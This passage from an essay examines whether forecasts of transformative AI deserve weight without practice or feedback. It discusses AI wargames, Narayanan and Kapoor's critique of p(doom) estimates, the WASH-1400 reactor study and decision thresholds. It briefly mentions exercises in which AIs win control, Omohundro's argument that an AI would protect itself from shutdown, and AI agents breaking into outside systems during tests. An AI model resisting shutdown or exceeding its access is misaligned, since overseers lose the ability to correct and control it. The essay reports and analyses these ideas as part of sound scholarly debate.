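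A repeatable history could therefore be very good practice at stating probabilities. People could also learn from it that what happened wasn't bound to happen, and researchers could use it to test whether forecasters do better in teams or with a checklist. But forecasters can't learn from it which causes matter in the real world. Civilization V has a fixed set of technologies, and its designers gave each computer-controlled leader a set of typical behaviours, so a forecaster who learns that one leader usually breaks his treaties has learned nothing about real governments.

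There seems to be no published evidence on whether people who improved at the game also became better at answering real counterfactual questions. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters to predict the results of randomised trials that haven't been published yet, since such trials show what happens both with and without a policy.

### Learning the game instead of the world

The main objection to AI exercises is that their feedback comes from the designers' assumptions. A player can improve from game to game and feel she is starting to understand AI, when she is only learning what the designers believe.

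Dice show how this can happen. Suppose, with invented rules, that a company puts three units of talent into a project every turn and succeeds if any die shows a 5 or a 6. Its chance of success is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 70\%$$

If only a 6 counts as success, the chance falls to about 42%. The company needs three successes along a chain of technologies to reach an advanced system, which takes about 4.3 turns on average under the first rule and 7.1 under the second. With two-year turns, that is about 8.5 years or 14 years. People who played either version often enough would get a feeling, based on the dice, for how long advanced AI takes.

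Avin and colleagues made AI advance quickly in their game, partly because slower progress would have required players to imagine the politics of 2050 or 2100, and partly to make the game more exciting. They tell players about this bias at the end, but Fischhoff's work on hindsight suggests that people can't easily ignore what they have just learned, even when asked to.

The choice of scenario can also largely decide who wins. One person who played two of the AI Futures Project's exercises said the humans won easily when the US government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent, because it arranged an international pause. When China was the worried and competent government instead, the AIs won easily. This may reflect a real difference in the two countries' influence over AI companies, or what the designers and the other players already believed about that influence. Players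 can't tell which from the game.

Using exercises as evidence is also somewhat circular. The AI Futures Project's early exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, which then became a basis for later exercises. If the later games develop much as the scenario did, the similarity would hardly be independent confirmation, because the scenario helped shape those games.

Acting out an event may make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then rated the candidate they had imagined winning as more likely to win. Someone who fights a robot insurgency in a wargame might raise her estimate of the chance of a real one for the same reason. So a change in people's forecasts after an exercise doesn't show that the forecasts have improved.

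Language models can play far more games than people can, but they don't solve this problem. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models' decisions broadly resembled the experts' but differed in important details, and could be more aggressive. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the experts' decisions resemble those of real governments.

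There is a good case for exercises when the aim is not to forecast. *Rehearsing the future* argues that taking on other people's roles uncovers blind spots, and some of these can be checked afterwards. If a player tries to shut down a data centre and nobody knows which agency has the power to do so, a lawyer can look it up. The answer doesn't depend on how realistic the rest of the game was.

An exercise can also show exactly where people disagree. Two experts may both say that AI is dangerous, then find during a game that one expects China to accept inspections and the other doesn't. They could turn this disagreement into a forecasting question about the next round of real negotiations, and the outcome would give them feedback.

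*Rehearsing the future* also compares practice under pressure to building "muscle memory". The comparison is most convincing for procedures that will be the same in a real emergency, such as contacting the right people. But a practised reaction can do harm in a crisis it doesn't suit, as it may have done on Flight 587. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is.

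A fairly cheap randomized trial could test whether exercises improve forecasting. Half of a large group of officials, chosen at random, would play an exercise, while the other half would spend the same number of hours reading and discussing a briefing on the same subject. Both groups would then forecast what governments and AI companies will do over the next year. If the players had better Brier scores over several hundred reasonably independent questions, that would be evidence that skill gained in exercises transfers to forecasting real events, at least those up to a year away.

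The organisers could also give some players dice that make AI advance quickly and others dice that make it advance slowly, then ask all of them to forecast real AI progress. If the players with the fast dice forecast faster progress, they would have absorbed the game's assumptions rather than learned about real AI.

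## Does the lack of a practice loop disqualify judgment about transformative AI?

Governments can't put off every decision about AI until someone finds a way to practise forecasting it. Some critics think they should ignore the forecasts in the meantime. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A judgment deserves an expert's weight only if the judge works with cues that reliably predict outcomes and has practised using them with good feedback.
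2. People who forecast transformative AI have neither the cues nor the practice.
3. Therefore, nobody's forecast of transformative AI deserves an expert's weight.

The requirement for cues and practice comes from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition. It is much less clear that every kind of judgment has to meet that requirement.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments relying on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which people in the field call p(doom). They think a forecaster has only three ways to try to justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

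A forecaster could count similar past events, as insurers count accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters have compared human extinction with the extinction of animal species, and AI's effects on society with those of the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from either comparison whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

She could calculate the number from a model, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable way to model AI, whose future depends on technological progress and politics.

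Or she could ask people to trust her judgment because her earlier forecasts were accurate. But an excellent record on elections wouldn't persuade us to believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

A record is also a poor test of how someone handles very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. She would give a one-in-a-million risk a probability ten thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score.

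That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. Suppose they answer the same ones, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ is the 1% floor, the better forecaster's average lead is $\varepsilon^3/3$ per question, and the variance of that lead is about $\varepsilon^4/3$. The number of questions needed is then

$$N \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times \varepsilon^4/3}{(\varepsilon^3/3)^2} \approx \frac{8.1}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 81{,}000$$

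Only about 810 of these would concern events with a chance below 1%, so a test of only rare events could be much shorter. It would still be hard to find 810 independent rare events, and the test couldn't include human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position. *At a glance*, a guide to their newsletter, still lists the essay among their foundational work in 2026. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", and that nobody can reliably estimate the effects of policies meant to reduce the risk either, since restricting access to AI might make a catastrophe more likely.

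They think people can usefully forecast milestones such as test scores and economic effects, so they object to only some forecasting about AI. Transformative AI falls somewhere between those milestones and the forecasts they object to, because it is an economic and social change that people could recognise afterwards, but it has almost no precedents.

### Arguments that other people can check

People often can't explain an intuition, so others have to judge it by the person's record and opportunities to learn. But others can check an explicit argument without knowing anything about the person who makes it.

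A well-tested theory can sometimes take the place of practice in forecasting. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Hans Bethe had calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. He had never practised forecasting atomic explosions, but other physicists could examine his calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example is similar, since no one has practised forecasting global catastrophes from impacts.

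Armstrong, who had studied predictions of AI dates with Sotala, considers expert opinion nearly worthless for saying when AI will arrive. But he trusts some arguments about what it would be like, because they depend less on the expertise of whoever makes them. He compares AI to the iPhone, which people failed to predict but which was still subject to the ordinary economics of copying and competition. One such argument, from Stephen Omohundro, is that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off.

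The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an even simpler argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A reader can reject either premise and explain why without asking whether philosophers are good forecasters.

However, everyone who checks an argument may share the same false assumption. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, were expert physicists working with a theory that had passed many tests. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons because they assumed that the most common form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. But it reacted, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

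Arguments about AI have much weaker theory behind them. Omohundro's argument assumes that a system will pursue its goals consistently, which future systems may not do. Even if he is right, his argument gives no date or probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave for their forecasts, and found mostly speculation rather than quantitative models. Other people can check such reasons for contradictions and gaps, but they can't determine that way whether the right probability is 1% or 10%.

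### Skill from other kinds of forecasting

A forecaster who hasn't practised on transformative AI may have practised on hundreds of other questions. Superforecasters did well on a wide range of topics, so some of their skill must carry over between questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success at forecasting some AI milestones is evidence that a person will do well on others.

It is unproven whether forecasting skill carries over to an event as unusual as transformative AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that good calibration on elections is no evidence of how good someone's forecast of an unprecedented event is. That is too strong, because a bad record is a reason to trust a forecaster less. If half of her 90% forecasts fail on ordinary questions, she is probably overconfident about distant ones too. A good record is less informative, because it shows only that she avoids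 some common mistakes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on early questions was not associated with either side's view of 2100.

### Estimating reactor accidents before they happen

Engineers often have to judge the safety of a machine that has never failed. They can test its parts and calculate how the whole machine is likely to behave. The US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400) did this for nuclear power plants before any reactor of the kind it covered had had a major accident.

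Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the work. His team started with a possible failure, such as a broken pipe, and asked whether each safety system would then work. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the two will happen together about once in 100,000 years. The team added up the rates of many such sequences and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

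Critics attacked the study, and in 1978 a review panel concluded that it had greatly understated its own uncertainty. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, *Reactor Safety Study*, the regulator then told its staff to use methods like the study's with caution. Two months later, in March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and its reputation recovered after both played a part in the accident.

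WASH-1400's numbers are harder to judge from one accident. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* puts US commercial experience by then at about 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), and finds the accident consistent with WASH-1400's estimate for a radioactive release of that kind. But WASH-1400 estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which implies only about a 2% chance of one within 400, so either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low. *Assessment of light water reactor safety since the Three Mile Island accident* concluded that reactors had been perhaps twice as prone to accidents as WASH-1400 estimated, and that improvements after 1979 may have made them two to three times safer than that estimate.

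An error of a factor of two would be impressive for a forecast that nobody could practise, but later experience suggests the error was larger. By the Fukushima accident in 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. The study's rate implies less than one core melt in that time, but cores had melted in three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American plants and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design.

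We also shouldn't assume the study is typical. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that the study's later vindication has given histories of the method a "narrative of inevitability". If Three Mile Island had failed in a way the team had overlooked, people would probably cite the study as a warning against such estimates.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon cited the study's success in a draft about advanced AI. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a later post on LessWrong, examined their example and found little in it relevant to AI. It also pointed out that the accident could have been a fluke, since reactors had been operating for so few years.

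The comparison still shows what forecasters need when they can't practice. Rasmussen's team knew a reactor's parts and had records of how often many of them failed. An AI forecaster can find figures for chip production, test scores and how quickly firms adopt software. But nobody has a complete list of the parts of a society adapting to AI, let alone their failure rates.

Even good figures for the parts may not be enough, because parts can fail together. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900, and testing the generators separately would not reveal this. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators for several reactors at once. The parts of an AI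 forecast also affect one another, and these interactions could easily matter more than the parts.

### Forecasts that little will change

If a lack of practice disqualifies alarming forecasts, it disqualifies reassuring ones too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun calls any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, but also says that catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is that low, or that it is as high as the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%.

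Narayanan makes long-range forecasts too. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, he accepts that AI may prove as transformative as electricity, but expects its effects to take "decades, not months or years" because society absorbed earlier technologies slowly. The comparison is reasonable and rests on more cases than most predictions of sudden change, but it still depends on a judgment that AI belongs among those cases. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that he and Kapoor move too quickly from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that AI is continuous with past technologies.

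Some of their forecasts can be checked fairly soon. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) predicted that AI would keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed their earlier expectations in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They thought many had held up, but admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. Their admission is a good reason to take them seriously, and it shows that sceptics need feedback as much as the people they criticise.

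Narayanan and Kapoor defend treating the two sides differently. They say the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, and in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) they argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification. This principle of government determines who has to justify a policy. Many people would accept it, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2024 essay, they also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented under that essay, it is hard to see how they could be confident about that if the risks are so uncertain.

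### Three different conclusions

People who discuss these arguments often run together three claims:

- The forecaster has no demonstrated skill.
- The forecast has no evidential value.
- The forecast should not guide decisions.

The claim about skill is correct for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, since nobody has a record on that question or on enough similar ones. But the forecasts may still be useful evidence. Suppose engineers warn that a new kind of bridge is unsafe, and nobody has ever scored their warnings. If they would give this warning about 60% of unsafe bridges and 30% of safe ones, it doubles the odds that the bridge is unsafe. Someone who had put the chance at 10% should raise it to about 18%. Without a record, she can't know those percentages or how far to change her estimate, but that doesn't mean she should ignore the warning.

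A critic who thinks the forecasts have no evidential value needs a further argument, such as that people would make the same forecasts whatever the truth was. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, and that they then see little evidence that could change their minds. If that fully explained the forecasts, a 10% estimate would be evidence only about the forecaster. Neither side persuaded the other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which fits this explanation but is also consistent with both sides weighing the same weak evidence differently.

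Whether a forecast should guide decisions depends partly on who is deciding. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That would rule out acting on an unexplained forecast, even if the forecaster were highly skilled. A company choosing how to protect its own computers owes the public much less of an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. But an official who rejects every forecast must still choose whether to act or leave things as they are.

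### When the probability changes the decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can let a company release a powerful AI system now or make it wait six months for more testing. The delay would cost $10 billion in lost benefits. A disaster would cost $400 billion, and testing would halve its probability, $p$. If the government wants the lowest expected cost, it should require the delay when

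$$0.5 \times p \times 400 > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 5\%$$

At 1%, the delay saves an expected $2 billion and isn't worth its cost. At 10%, it saves $20 billion and is. The choice would be easier if the same protection cost much less or much more:

| Cost of the delay | Worth it if $p$ exceeds | Choice at 1% | Choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5% | Delay | Delay |
| $10 billion | 5% | Release | Delay |
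| $60 billion | 30% | Release | Release |

If the delay costs $1 billion or $60 billion, people who put the risk at 1% would make the same choice as people who put it at 10%, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. A researcher commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter therefore recommends working out the decision thresholds first.

Real disagreements can be much wider. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. If people disagreed that much about the invented disaster, the expected saving could range from $0.2 billion to $50 billion. Everyone would agree on whether a delay was worthwhile only if it cost less than $0.2 billion or more than $50 billion.

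Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that help whatever the risk is, such as protecting whistleblowers, strengthening hospitals' computer security and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Many of these would be useful even if AI never caused a catastrophe, so the decision to adopt them hardly depends on $p$. *Radical Optionality* also proposes policies for a broad range of scenarios, but it begins by assuming a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. Someone who thought the chance was practically zero would have little reason to pay for measures that help only if transformative AI arrives.

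The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If the disaster cost a thousand times more, the $10 billion delay would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.005%. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a tiny, unsupported probability of extinction could justify almost any policy. But if a delay made disaster more likely by letting a less careful rival take the lead, no value of $p$ would justify it. People who argue only about $p$ can miss the more important question of whether the policy works.

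### What to change in practice

Someone who accepts only that AI forecasters have no demonstrated skill can still use forecasts, but her ranges should usually be wider. Wider ranges can give her more reason to prepare for both an early arrival and a long wait. Suppose she thinks transformative AI is about 20 years away, with an 80% chance that it will take between 15 and 27 years. If her uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, she gives only about a 0.1% chance that it will arrive within 10 years. If she keeps the same middle estimate but widens the range to between 7 and 57 years, that chance rises to about 20%, as does the chance that it will take more than 40 years.

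She should also ask for reasons before numbers, because the same number can mean very different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that in an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane. Lohn suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome.

He illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Any of the other three could have a star, so the die has between one and four. Lohn therefore describes your position with three numbers: 1/6 for a star, 2/6 against and 3/6 unknown. A single estimate of 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, would not show that half the die is unknown.

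An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean 25% for, 75% against and nothing unknown. She might also mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown, since the evidence she has is still one part for and three parts against. An official who hears only "25%" can't tell which she means without asking for her reasons, which would also show whether the evidence concerns the catastrophe itself or only a step towards it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers with long experience of debates about nuclear power and climate, recommends closely examining the pathways and assumptions behind precise-looking numbers in this way.

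Finally, a forecaster's fame or seniority should count for less. Lohn shows how an analyst could discount an expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one. If the analyst considers her 30% reliable, the expert's view becomes 6% for catastrophe, 24% against and 70% unknown. The 30% would be a guess, since nobody has measured how reliable such experts are, but the analyst can also try 10% and 60% and see whether the decision changes.
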